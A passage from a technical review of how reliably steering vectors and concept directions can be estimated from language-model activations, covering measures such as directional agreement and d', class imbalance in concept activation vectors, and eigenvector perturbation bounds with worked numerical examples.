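A step of this length would by itself make $R$ equal to 16, which is about the value for the least steerable datasets. If this explanation is right, using equal numbers of A and B answers in every subset would remove the error without extra prompts. This explanation is supported by Braun's result that average agreement was at least 0.96 in all 36 datasets when the contrast was created with instructions and the answer token was left out.

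### Which measurements predict steering

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering works much better for some concepts than for others, and that spurious biases can account for much of its effect on individual prompts. Braun used their measure of steerability, which is based on the gap between the two answers' logits (the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens). Braun added each direction at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and fitted a line to the average gap at each strength. The slope of that line is the steerability.

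Braun also found that steering moved the gap the wrong way for about a third of all test prompts, and for between 3 and 50 percent of the prompts in individual datasets.

Besides directional agreement, Braun tested how well the direction separates the two classes. Projecting every activation onto the direction gives one number per activation, and the discriminability index $d'$ compares the two sets of numbers:

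$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2+s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the class means and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ the variances. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.65, $d'$ is 3.1. For Gaussian classes of equal width, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a $d'$ of 3 to 0.98.

The noise ratio $R$ includes variance in every direction, while $d'$ includes only variance along the estimated direction. Usually, $d'$ falls as $R$ rises. For unpaired groups with noise equally strong in $k$ directions, $d' = \sqrt{2k/R}$. With $k=30$, $d'$ is 4.5 at $R=3$ and 1.6 at $R=24$.

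Like directional agreement, $d'$ is too high in small samples, because the same activations determine the direction and are then projected onto it. With 30 equally noisy directions and no real difference between the classes, $d'$ would still be about 0.5 with 250 prompts per class and 2.4 with 10. Computing $d'$ on held-out prompts avoids the problem.

Across the 36 datasets, higher directional agreement and higher $d'$ both correlated with larger steering effects and with fewer prompts being steered the wrong way. All of these rank correlations were statistically significant. Datasets whose directions converged quickly were also easier to steer. The rank correlation between steerability and the subset agreement in the appendix table is about 0.74.

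Some of the relation with effect size comes from the measurement itself, because Braun added each mean difference without rescaling it. When the individual differences disagree, they partly cancel and leave a shorter mean, which has less effect on the model even if its direction is perfect. The share of prompts steered the wrong way is better evidence, since lengthening a vector mostly changes the size of its effect, not its sign.

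### Tests on newer models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the analysis on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of the mean difference by the sum of the two classes' variances, so it equals $1/R$ for unpaired groups. They correlated this ratio with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

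| Predictor | Correlation in each model | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The last row measures how many dimensions the paired differences occupy locally, and it predicts little. Controlling for dataset shows that layers with less noise tend to be easier to steer even within one dataset.

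Neighbouring layers have similar activations, though, so the 38 datasets and 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B give far fewer than 1,216 independent observations. Bhattarai and Alhanai also checked whether the length of the mean difference could explain the result. On the persona datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio generally predicted steerability better than length did, except in one of the six models.

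*Sweep Less, Steer More* uses $d'$ to choose a layer. For five behaviours in three models, it compares a full search, with 110 steering runs per behaviour, to a search of only the three layers with the highest $d'$. On multiple-choice questions, the shorter search achieved a median of 97 percent of the full search's improvement. On free-form text, the median was 90 to 100 percent, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

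Predicting success on individual prompts was harder. On multiple-choice questions, the position of an answer's activation along the direction almost perfectly indicated whether the answer showed the behaviour for the three behaviours with $d'$ of roughly 5 to 10, but was close to useless for the two with $d'$ of 1.7 to 2.5. Results for free-form text were inconsistent.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*) studied 50 behaviours in free-form text and found almost no correlation between separation and steering in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.045). That sample size gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes correlations as strong as those in the multiple-choice studies.

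This result doesn't contradict the findings on $d'$, because Bas and Novak used a different measure of separation. They describe it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores. Neither version divides by the variance, so a large mean difference would count as good separation even with a lot of noise around it. The result does suggest that raw separation is a poor guide to steering in free-form text.

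### Estimation noise or no single direction

Steering may be weak because the direction is badly estimated, in which case more prompts would help, or because no single direction captures the behaviour. Braun and colleagues leave open whether low directional agreement comes from the behaviour or from the training data. The thesis mostly attributes it to the behaviour, although its evidence is correlational.

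Estimation noise is too small to explain most of the failures in Braun's data. Each of these directions was estimated from 250 pairs, which gives an expected cosine to the population direction of 0.97 at $R=15$, 0.95 at $R=24$ and 0.85 at $R=99$. If steering depends mainly on the component along the population direction, errors of this size would weaken it by 3 to 15 percent, which is too little to make it fail on half of the prompts. With 10 pairs and $R=24$, the expected cosine is only 0.54, so noise could cause a large share of the failures when the prompt set is small.

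Some datasets in the appendix table are exceptions, with directions that are easy to estimate but steer badly. The dataset ranked 32nd for steerability has an average subset agreement of 0.90, equal to that of the top-ranked dataset, and the one ranked 29th has 0.87. The directions from instructions were precise for every behaviour, but on average they steered no better than the others. This comparison may slightly favour the answer-token directions, because their training questions had the same format as the test questions.

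Bhattarai and Alhanai use a simulation to support the opposite view, that steering works when the estimate is close to the true direction. They generated artificial activations with one known direction and computed the mean difference from 400 pairs in each of 6,000 runs. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions.

The error formula already predicts this, because with the number of pairs fixed, the expected cosine depends only on $R$ and rises with it. The simulation also assumes that a single true direction exists, which is disputed for real behaviours. It therefore confirms that the signal-to-noise ratio measures estimation error, but it doesn't show that estimation error is why steering fails.

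Low directional agreement doesn't settle the question either, because very different datasets can produce the same value. Suppose half of a dataset's paired differences are $(1, \sqrt3)$ and half are $(1, -\sqrt3)$, and only the first coordinate affects the behaviour. The mean is $(1,0)$, directional agreement is 0.5, and adding the mean steers every prompt correctly. Now suppose three quarters of the differences are $(1,0)$ and one quarter are $(-1,0)$, because the behaviour has the opposite representation for those prompts. Directional agreement is still 0.5, but adding the mean steers a quarter of the prompts the wrong way. $R$ is 3 in both cases, so the two estimates are equally precise on average. More pairs would make both more precise, but adding the second mean would still steer a quarter of the prompts the wrong way.

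Braun also looked for better directions with two linear classifiers. In the least steerable datasets, the classes overlapped along the mean difference but hardly at all along the logistic regression direction. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because the classifiers were tested on the same activations they were fitted to.

Steering can also fail because the model doesn't turn the direction into output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and checked whether this produced the correct next word. Across 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is in, each concept's highest accuracy across layers had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of steering in five models.

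In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network could recover the right answer from the activations more than 70 percent of the time for all five of Billa's main task types. The model's own output step recovered no right answers from those activations. Steering at those layers by adding a mean difference also had almost no effect on the answer, even though the information was present.

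Billa's method needs a behaviour that shows in a single word, so it covers factual completions better than traits such as sycophancy. The 24 concepts had only about 22 prompts per class, so estimation noise may have caused some of the failures. In Billa's demonstration on a small Llama model, however, the refusal direction separated the two classes almost perfectly at the middle layer, and steering worked there.

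## Classifier directions when one class of examples is scarce

Most of the directions discussed so far came from two groups of examples of equal size. In practice, examples for one group are often much easier to collect. A company may have millions of harmless requests but only thirty examples of the misuse it wants to detect. Research on explaining image classifiers has dealt with this imbalance since *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors.

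A concept activation vector is a direction for a concept such as "striped". To find it, an analyst trains a linear classifier to distinguish one layer's activations for images that show the concept from those for random images, then uses the classifier's weight vector as the direction. Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept in some experiments.

They used the vector to test whether a concept influences a classification, for example whether stripes matter for "zebra". For each zebra image, they measured the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the network's zebra logit rises as the activation moves along the vector. The concept's score is the share of zebra images with positive sensitivity, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. Different random images give different vectors and scores, so they typically retrained the vector 500 times with different random images and tested whether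 the average score differed from 0.5.

### The 1/N theorem

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much the vector depends on the draw of random examples. They hold the $n$ concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, $N$, grow. The classifier is logistic regression with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on its weight vector $w$. Their theorem states that

$$\sqrt N\,(w_N - w_\infty) \to \mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

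so for large $N$ the vector scatters around a fixed limit $w_\infty$ in a Gaussian cloud. With a further technical condition, the variance summed over all coordinates falls as $1/N$.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- Random examples surround the mean of the concept examples, so that some lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's offset falls at the rate needed to match the growing imbalance.
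- The weight vector converges to a fixed limit.
- Very large activations are rare enough that certain exponential averages stay finite.

The third assumption is a large part of what one would want to prove. *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Owen, 2007) supports it for classifiers without a penalty, proving that the weights approach a useful limit as the number of random examples grows, if those examples surround the concept mean and have light tails. In one example, the random values follow a standard normal distribution and the single concept value is 1. The weight is 1.57 with 10 random values, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000, approaching a limit of 1. In another, the random values lie between 0 and 1 and the concept mean is 1.25, so they don't surround it. The weight rises from 2.85 with 10 random values to 9.54 with 100,000, with no sign of levelling off, though a penalty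 would keep it finite.

Owen also found that the limit depends on the scarce examples only through their mean. In a dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active, replacing all the active compounds with one point at their mean changed each of the six weights by much less than its standard error. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, extended the result to many other classifiers. Some have the same limit as logistic regression, but others, including those trained with AdaBoost's loss, have limits that depend on more than the mean.

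With a penalty, the limit depends on the concept examples only through their mean $\bar x$ and their number $n$. If the random activations are Gaussian with mean $\mu_2$ and covariance matrix $C$, the equations in Wenkmann and Garreau's proof give

$$w_\infty = \left(C + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}(\bar x - \mu_2).$$

When $\lambda/n$ is large compared with the variances in $C$, the classifier's direction is almost parallel to the difference in means. A strong penalty or a small concept set therefore moves it closer to this simpler estimator.

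The variance falls as $1/N$, but without a penalty the number of examples needed can still be very large. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) calculates the variance for one-dimensional Gaussian data. If the concept mean lies $z$ standard deviations from the random mean, and the random values have variance 1, the variance of the weight is about $e^{z^2}(z^2+1)/N$. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 540 random examples at $z=1$ and 8 million at $z=3$. (The paper gives the second figure as roughly $10^8$, which is more than its variance formula implies.) Harmful and harmless prompts often lie this far apart, so a classifier direction needs a penalty even when harmless prompts are plentiful.

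### Difference in means and support vector machines

The variance of a difference-in-means direction is exactly proportional to $1/N$ for every $N$, because the concept mean is fixed and only the mean of the random examples varies.

Wenkmann and Garreau also give a version for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The loss is an average over all examples, and the concept examples' share of it shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so the limiting loss in the theorem has no term for them. A classifier can bring this limiting loss to zero by setting $w = 0$ and labelling everything as random. A vector that converges in this limit therefore carries no information about the concept.

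Giving each class the same total weight fixes this. The variance is then provably at most $2K^2/(\lambda^2 N)$, where $K$ is the largest possible length of an activation. The proof also covers support vector machines with curved boundaries.

### Experiments with images, tables and text

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the law on image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census data, text models, and models that combine images with text. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each value, and repeated the procedure ten times. They fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the summed variance. The table gives some of these fits and the values they imply.

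| Model | Estimator | Fitted curve | At $N=30$ | At $N=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text) | difference in means | $2.42/N$ | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| BERT (text) | logistic regression | $4.02/N + 0.121$ | 0.255 | 0.134 |
| BERT (text) | support vector machine | $2.69/N + 0.215$ | 0.305 | 0.224 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | difference in means | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | 0.252 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | 0.357 | 0.126 |
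| ResNet-50 (images) | support vector machine | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.588 | 0.498 |
| CLIP (images and text) | logistic regression | $6.72/N + 0.079$ | 0.303 | 0.101 |

They conclude that variability falls roughly as $1/N$ in every setting. This describes the difference in means well but, because of the constants involved, fits the classifiers poorly over this range. In BERT, an older text model trained here to classify film reviews, using ten times as many random examples cut the variance tenfold for the difference in means, but by only about half for logistic regression and a quarter for the support vector machine. The theorem concerns the limit of large $N$, and 300 examples may be too few to reach it in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

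Even the difference in means, whose variance should follow $1/N$ exactly, had a constant of 0.21 in one of the census fits. This constant could come from rescaling each vector to unit length before computing the variance.

The experiments also include SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model and the closest of those tested to the models in safety research. The concepts were lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives, and the random examples came from film reviews. The variability fell as $N$ grew at both layers tested, but the published curves have no fitted constants, so it is unclear how much of the classifiers' variance would remain at large $N$ in this model.

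In the census network, changing the random seed that initialises the classifier made almost no difference, so most of the variation came from the choice of random examples. Layer, normalisation and penalty strength all changed the variance, so one setup may need more examples than another.

### Why a score can stay unstable

The concept score often stopped improving while the vector was still becoming more precise. For logistic regression in ResNet-50, the fitted variance of the score was $0.0396/N + 0.00134$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. At 300 random examples, the constant term made up about nine tenths of the variance.

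Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity to the limiting vector is zero. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and a borderline input's sign depends on the remaining error in the estimated vector, however small that error is. All the signs in a run are computed from the same vector, so borderline inputs can flip together. If 20 percent of the zebra images flipped together, the score would jump by 0.2 between runs, and adding more zebra images wouldn't prevent this.

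This explanation is probably incomplete. Exact zeros should be rare when activations vary continuously, and the sign of a small but nonzero sensitivity stops changing once $N$ is large enough. Part of the plateau may instead come from vectors that have not converged. For the difference in means in BERT's fourth layer, the vector's variance had almost no constant term, and neither did the score's variance ($0.449/N$).

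Small errors in the direction can also change a safety monitor's decision on any request near its threshold, even if they barely change the request's score.

### Averaging runs and dividing a budget

Averaging the scores of $s$ independent runs divides their variance by $s$. Suppose an analyst has $T$ random examples and splits them into $s$ separate sets of $T/s$. If one run has variance $a/N + b$, the average has variance

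$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{T/s} + b\right) = \frac{a}{T} + \frac{b}{s}.$$

Splitting the examples across runs leaves the first term unchanged and shrinks the second. Under the ResNet-50 fit, a single run with 2,000 random examples would have a standard deviation of 0.037, while the average of 40 runs with 50 examples each would have a standard deviation of 0.007. The single-run figure extrapolates the fit well beyond 300 examples. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed that the variance falls with $s$ when the total stays at 2,000.

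This formula leaves out a bias that affects very small runs. Noise in the vector makes the sign of a weak sensitivity closer to random, which pulls its contribution to the average score towards 0.5. More runs reduce the scatter around that shifted value but do not correct the shift.

Their advice therefore depends on the purpose. For a stable score, they recommend many runs with a modest number of random examples each. For a stable direction, which steering needs, they recommend a difference in means with as many random examples as is practical. Splitting these examples into $s$ equal sets doesn't help, because the average of the sets' mean differences is exactly the mean difference from all the examples together.

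The difference in means is also quick to compute. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) found it 46 times faster on average than a support vector machine across image models, with similar accuracy.

### The floor set by the scarce class

All these results assume a fixed set of concept examples. In safety work, those examples are a sample of harmful prompts. A different sample of thirty would give a different direction, and adding harmless prompts cannot remove this sampling error.

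For a difference in means, the earlier formula for groups of different sizes gives the size of that error. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the total variances of the harmful and harmless activations, and $\Delta$ the true mean difference. With unlimited harmless prompts, the term $S_2/N$ vanishes, which leaves

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{S_1}{n\|\Delta\|^2}}}, \qquad \tan\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{S_1}{n\|\Delta\|^2}}.$$

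If both groups have the same variance, $S_1/\|\Delta\|^2$ is half the noise ratio $R$. For refusal in Gemma, where $R \approx 2.7$, the floor with thirty harmful prompts is an angle whose tangent is $\sqrt{1.35/30} = 0.21$, which is 12 degrees (a cosine of 0.98). For a behaviour with $R = 24$, the floor with thirty prompts is 32 degrees (a cosine of 0.85).

| Harmless prompts, with 30 harmful | Angle at $R=2.7$ | Angle at $R=24$ |
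|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17° | 42° |
| 60 | 15° | 38° |
| 120 | 13° | 35° |
| 300 | 13° | 34° |
| unlimited | 12° | 32° |

Adding unlimited harmless prompts improves the estimated direction exactly as much as doubling both groups from 30 to 60 prompts. Most of the gain comes early. With ten harmless prompts for each harmful one, the squared tangent is only 10 percent above its lower limit. Halving that limit takes four times as many harmful prompts.

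Balancing the groups by discarding harmless prompts therefore wastes information. For hate speech, Joad and colleagues had 47 harmful and 430 harmless prompts but used 32 of each. At $R = 2.7$, using all 477 would reduce the expected angle from 16 degrees to 10.

When one harmful prompt costs as much as $k$ harmless ones, the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts that minimises $S_1/n + S_2/N$ for a fixed budget is $N/n = \sqrt{k\,S_2/S_1}$. With equal variances and $k = 100$, the best ratio is ten harmless prompts for each harmful one.

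The error in a classifier's direction also has a floor, because the direction's limit depends on the same sample mean $\bar x$. Without a penalty, the classifier multiplies the error in that mean by the inverse covariance matrix, which magnifies errors along low-variance directions. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in both groups. The average of thirty prompts then has standard errors of 0.18 and 0.018. Multiplying by the inverse variances, 1 and 100, turns these into 0.18 and 1.8, so the second coordinate contributes ten times as much error as the first.

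### Why repeated runs can hide the floor

Repeating the estimate with new random examples doesn't measure the error caused by having few concept examples, because that error is the same in every run. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept 60 concept images fixed and drew 30 different sets of 60 random images. Across eight image models, the average cosine similarity between vectors from different runs ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 for the mean-based method. For the support vector machine, which had results for seven of the models, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45.

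The mean-based cosines look respectable, but their chance level is high. If the concept images had the same true mean as the random ones, two runs would still share the error in the concept average. With groups of equal size and variance, that error makes up half of each vector's squared length, so the expected cosine is 0.5. More generally, a cosine of $c$ between runs implies a cosine to the population direction of

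$$\cos(\hat v,\Delta) \approx \sqrt{2c-1}.$$

This calculation lowers 0.60 to 0.45 and 0.83 to 0.81. It is rough, since the reported figures average over many concepts and layers, but it shows how much a fixed concept set can make an estimate look better than it is. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept because classification accuracy stayed high above that number, but high accuracy does not guarantee an accurate direction.

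A meaningless concept can also pass the significance test that Kim and colleagues proposed if every run uses the same concept images. The resulting vectors all lean partly in the same direction, which can push the score consistently above or below 0.5. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5.

In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and drew new ones from a larger pool for each run, so their results included the error from sampling those examples. The vectors generally became more stable as the concept sets grew, for images, census data, text and CLIP.

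## Subspaces from principal components and the role of the eigengap

A difference in means gives a single direction, so researchers who suspect that a behaviour occupies several dimensions usually compute principal components or singular vectors of the paired differences and keep the first few. The estimate of a mean difference improves steadily as the prompt set grows, but an estimated component can stay close to random until the set passes a certain size. It can also shift from one direction to another when the two have nearly the same variance.

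### What centring removes

Let the paired differences have population mean $\Delta$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference first, so with unlimited prompts its first component is the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Without centring, the first singular vector is instead the top eigenvector of

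$$M = \Sigma + \Delta\Delta^\top .$$

Im and Li show why this matters with an idealised dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The differences all equal $v^*$, so $\Sigma$ is zero and no direction has more variance than any other. The first principal component is therefore undefined, even though the data contain a perfect steering direction. The uncentred matrix is $v^*v^{*\top}$, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along $v^*$, so the uncentred singular vector recovers the direction up to its sign.

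Real differences are never identical, but centring still made steering worse in Im and Li's experiments. On seven multiple-choice datasets, steering with the mean difference beat steering with the centred component by 6 to 48 percentage points. The centred component averaged 53 percent accuracy on questions with two possible answers. Some of its lowest scores, such as 32 percent on the self-awareness dataset, may come from a wrong sign. Im and Li tried only positive steering strengths, so a component with the wrong sign would have pushed the model away from the target answer.

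Some software always subtracts the mean. A researcher can get around this by first reversing the sign of a random half of the differences. This leaves every product $dd^\top$ unchanged and moves the mean close to zero, so subtracting it removes almost nothing.

Even without centring, the first singular vector can miss $\Delta$. If the differences vary little along $\Delta$, the vector follows it only if $\|\Delta\|^2$ is larger than $\lambda_1$, the variance along the strongest unrelated direction. Dividing the total variance by each side shows that this is equivalent to the noise ratio $R$ being smaller than the effective rank $r$. A behaviour with $R=3$ and $r=30$ easily meets this condition, but with $R=24$ and $r=10$ the first singular vector follows the unrelated direction, however many prompts the researcher collects.

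### Why near-ties make eigenvectors turn

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the instability. Let the population matrix have eigenvalues $1+g$ and $1$ along the two axes, and let sampling add a small error $e$ off the diagonal:

$$\hat M = \begin{pmatrix} 1+g & e \\ e & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{g},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle by which the top eigenvector turns. With the error fixed at $e=0.05$, the angle depends on the gap $g$ as follows.

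| Gap between the eigenvalues | Angle of the top eigenvector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3° |
| 0.2 | 13° |
| 0.1 | 23° |
| 0.01 | 42° |

An error of $-0.05$ rotates the vector in the opposite direction, so at a gap of 0.01, two prompt samples with opposite errors would give top components 84 degrees apart. Yet neither eigenvalue moves by more than 0.05, so the variance of the top component is easy to estimate even when its direction is hard to estimate.

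The plane containing both eigenvectors has not moved. If a third eigenvalue were much smaller than these two, a researcher who kept both components would get a stable subspace even though the individual eigenvectors are unstable. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compares whole subspaces instead of individual eigenvectors for this reason.

### The Davis–Kahan theorem

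The theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 extends this reasoning to symmetric matrices of any size. Let $M$ be the population matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_p$, and let $\hat M = M + E$ be its estimate, with eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \hat\lambda_p$. The columns of $V$ and $\hat V$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors of each. $\Theta$ is the diagonal matrix of principal angles between the two subspaces. The operator norm $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$ is the largest factor by which $E$ stretches any vector, so $\|\sin\Theta\|_{\text{op}}$ is the sine of the largest principal angle. The theorem states that

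$$\|\sin\Theta(\hat V,V)\|_{\text{op}} \le \frac{\|E\|_{\text{op}}}{\lambda_k-\hat\lambda_{k+1}},$$

provided that the denominator is positive.

The denominator is awkward because it mixes a population eigenvalue with a sample one. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced it with the eigengap, the difference between the last population eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped:

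$$\|\sin\Theta(\hat V,V)\|_F \le \frac{2\min\!\left(\sqrt{k}\,\|E\|_{\text{op}},\ \|E\|_F\right)}{\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}} .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the left side combines all $k$ angles. For the first component alone, the bound is $\sin\theta \le 2\|E\|_{\text{op}}/(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)$. For a single later component, the gap is the distance from its eigenvalue to the nearer adjacent eigenvalue.

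For the largest angle, the factor of 2 follows from Weyl's inequality, by which no eigenvalue moves by more than $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$. If this error is less than half the eigengap, the denominator in the original theorem is at least half the eigengap, so the bound is at most twice the error divided by the eigengap. Otherwise, the new bound is at least 1 and holds trivially, because a sine cannot exceed 1.

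In the two-by-two example, the bound on the sine is 0.1 when the gap is 1, and the actual sine is 0.05. When the gap is 0.1, the actual sine is only 0.38, but the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no sine exceeds 1.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows that the factor of 2 in the bound is necessary. The population matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and the estimate is diagonal with entries 1.99 and 2. The error is 1.01, barely more than half the gap of 2, yet the top eigenvector turns by 90 degrees. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* states the bound without the factor, and this example violates that version for top components.

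### Singular vectors and Wedin's theorem

Wedin's theorem of 1972 does the same job for matrices that need not be square, so it applies directly to the matrix $H$ of stacked differences. Write $H = A + E$, where $A$ is the noise-free part with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ Miao, Qu and Zhang (2026), in *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis*, a paper on statistics for spatial genomics, give a convenient form. If the error is at most half the gap between singular values, then

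$$\|\sin\Theta(\hat V,V)\|_{\text{op}} \le \frac{2\|E\|_{\text{op}}}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}} .$$

Yu and colleagues also give a version for singular vectors. It holds for errors of any size, and its denominator uses squared singular values.

To apply the theorem to steering, suppose each difference is $\Delta$ plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Every row of $A$ is then $\Delta$, and its only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt n\,\|\Delta\|$. The noise matrix has a norm of at most about $\sqrt{n\lambda_1}+\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance. Substituting both gives

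$$\sin\theta \lesssim 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{R}{r}}+\sqrt{\frac{R}{n}}\right).$$

The term $\sqrt{R/n}$ is the tangent of the mean difference's error angle. The term $\sqrt{R/r}$ accounts for noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Such noise can tilt the first singular vector no matter how many prompts are used, so this term does not shrink as prompts are added.

The rough estimates for refusal in Gemma were $R=2.7$ and an effective rank of 30. With 32 pairs, the bound would be $2(0.30+0.29)=1.18$, which is too large to guarantee anything. The mean difference from the same 32 pairs, however, would typically be only 16 degrees from $\Delta$.

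### How many prompts the guarantee requires

The Davis–Kahan theorem takes the error $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$ as given. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, worked out how it depends on the number of samples. For mean-zero Gaussian data, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|_{\text{op}} \asymp \lambda_1\max\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}},\ \frac{r}{n}\right), \qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\lambda_1}.$$

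The symbol $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors, so the error is bounded both above and below. The upper bound also holds for a wide class of distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Older bounds used the number of coordinates instead of the effective rank.

A worked example shows what this means for prompt sets. Set the unknown constants to one, and suppose the effective rank is 50, the researcher has 200 prompt pairs, and the eigengap is 0.4 times the top eigenvalue. The covariance error is then $\sqrt{50/200}=0.5$ times the top eigenvalue, and the bound on the sine of the first component's angle is

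$$\frac{2\times 0.5}{0.4}=2.5 .$$

The bound drops to 1 at 1,250 pairs. With fewer pairs, the theorem guarantees nothing, because no sine exceeds 1. Guaranteeing a sine of at most 0.2 (an angle of about 12 degrees) requires $\sqrt{50/n}=0.04$, or about 31,000 pairs. The required number of pairs is proportional to the effective rank and to the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it.

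Setting the constants to one understates the error. If the data have equal variance in all $p$ directions, the leading term of the error is $2\sqrt{p/n}$ rather than $\sqrt{p/n}$, and the example would need 125,000 pairs.

The uncentred matrix is much easier to estimate when the mean difference is strong, because its top eigenvalue is then roughly $\|\Delta\|^2$ and its effective rank roughly $1+R$. (The theorem assumes mean-zero data, but randomly reversing signs makes the mean zero without changing the matrix.) At $R=2.7$, with an effective rank of 30 for the noise, the gap is 0.91 times the top eigenvalue, and guaranteeing a sine of at most 0.2 takes about 450 pairs. The mean difference would typically reach the same accuracy with 65.

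### What usually happens: the spiked model

The Davis–Kahan bound covers the worst error of a given size, including one aimed straight at the narrowest gap. Random sampling rarely produces that error. The spiked covariance model describes the typical case instead, at the price of a strong assumption. *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) defines it as a low-dimensional signal covariance plus noise of equal strength in every direction. With one signal direction $u$ and a noise variance of 1, the covariance is

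$$\Sigma = I+\beta uu^\top ,$$

so $\beta$ is the extra variance along $u$ in multiples of the noise.

Let $\gamma=p/n$ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. As both grow with $\gamma$ fixed, the first component behaves in one of two ways. If $\beta\le\sqrt\gamma$, its cosine with $u$ tends to zero, so it contains no information about the signal. If $\beta>\sqrt\gamma$, the formula collected in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) becomes

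$$\cos^2\theta \to \frac{1-\gamma/\beta^2}{1+\gamma/\beta}.$$

The change at $\sqrt\gamma$ is known as the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, where the threshold of 0.71 falls between example signals of 0.5 and 1.5. The transition is sharp only in the limit. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that, for a fixed number of samples, the probability of losing the signal rises gradually with the noise.

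With 4,096 dimensions and 128 samples, $\gamma$ is 32 and the threshold is 5.7. The variance along the signal direction must then be at least 6.7 times the noise variance for the first component to point towards it at all, and far higher for the estimate to be accurate.

| Extra variance $\beta$ | Cosine to the true direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 90° |
| 10 | 0.40 | 66° |
| 20 | 0.59 | 53° |
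| 50 | 0.78 | 39° |
| 100 | 0.87 | 30° |

The top sample eigenvalue is large here with or without a signal. It would be $(1+\sqrt{32})^2\approx 44$ times the true noise variance with no signal and about 46 times with a signal of $\beta=10$, so a researcher who looked only at the variance of the first component could hardly tell the two cases apart.

The model also shows how pessimistic the worst-case guarantee is. In the example with an effective rank of 50 and a gap of 0.4, suppose the rest of the variance is noise spread equally over 82 other directions, each with a variance of 0.6 times the top eigenvalue.

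| Prompt pairs | Guaranteed sine | Typical sine in the spiked model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 0.98 |
| 1,250 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 31,000 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

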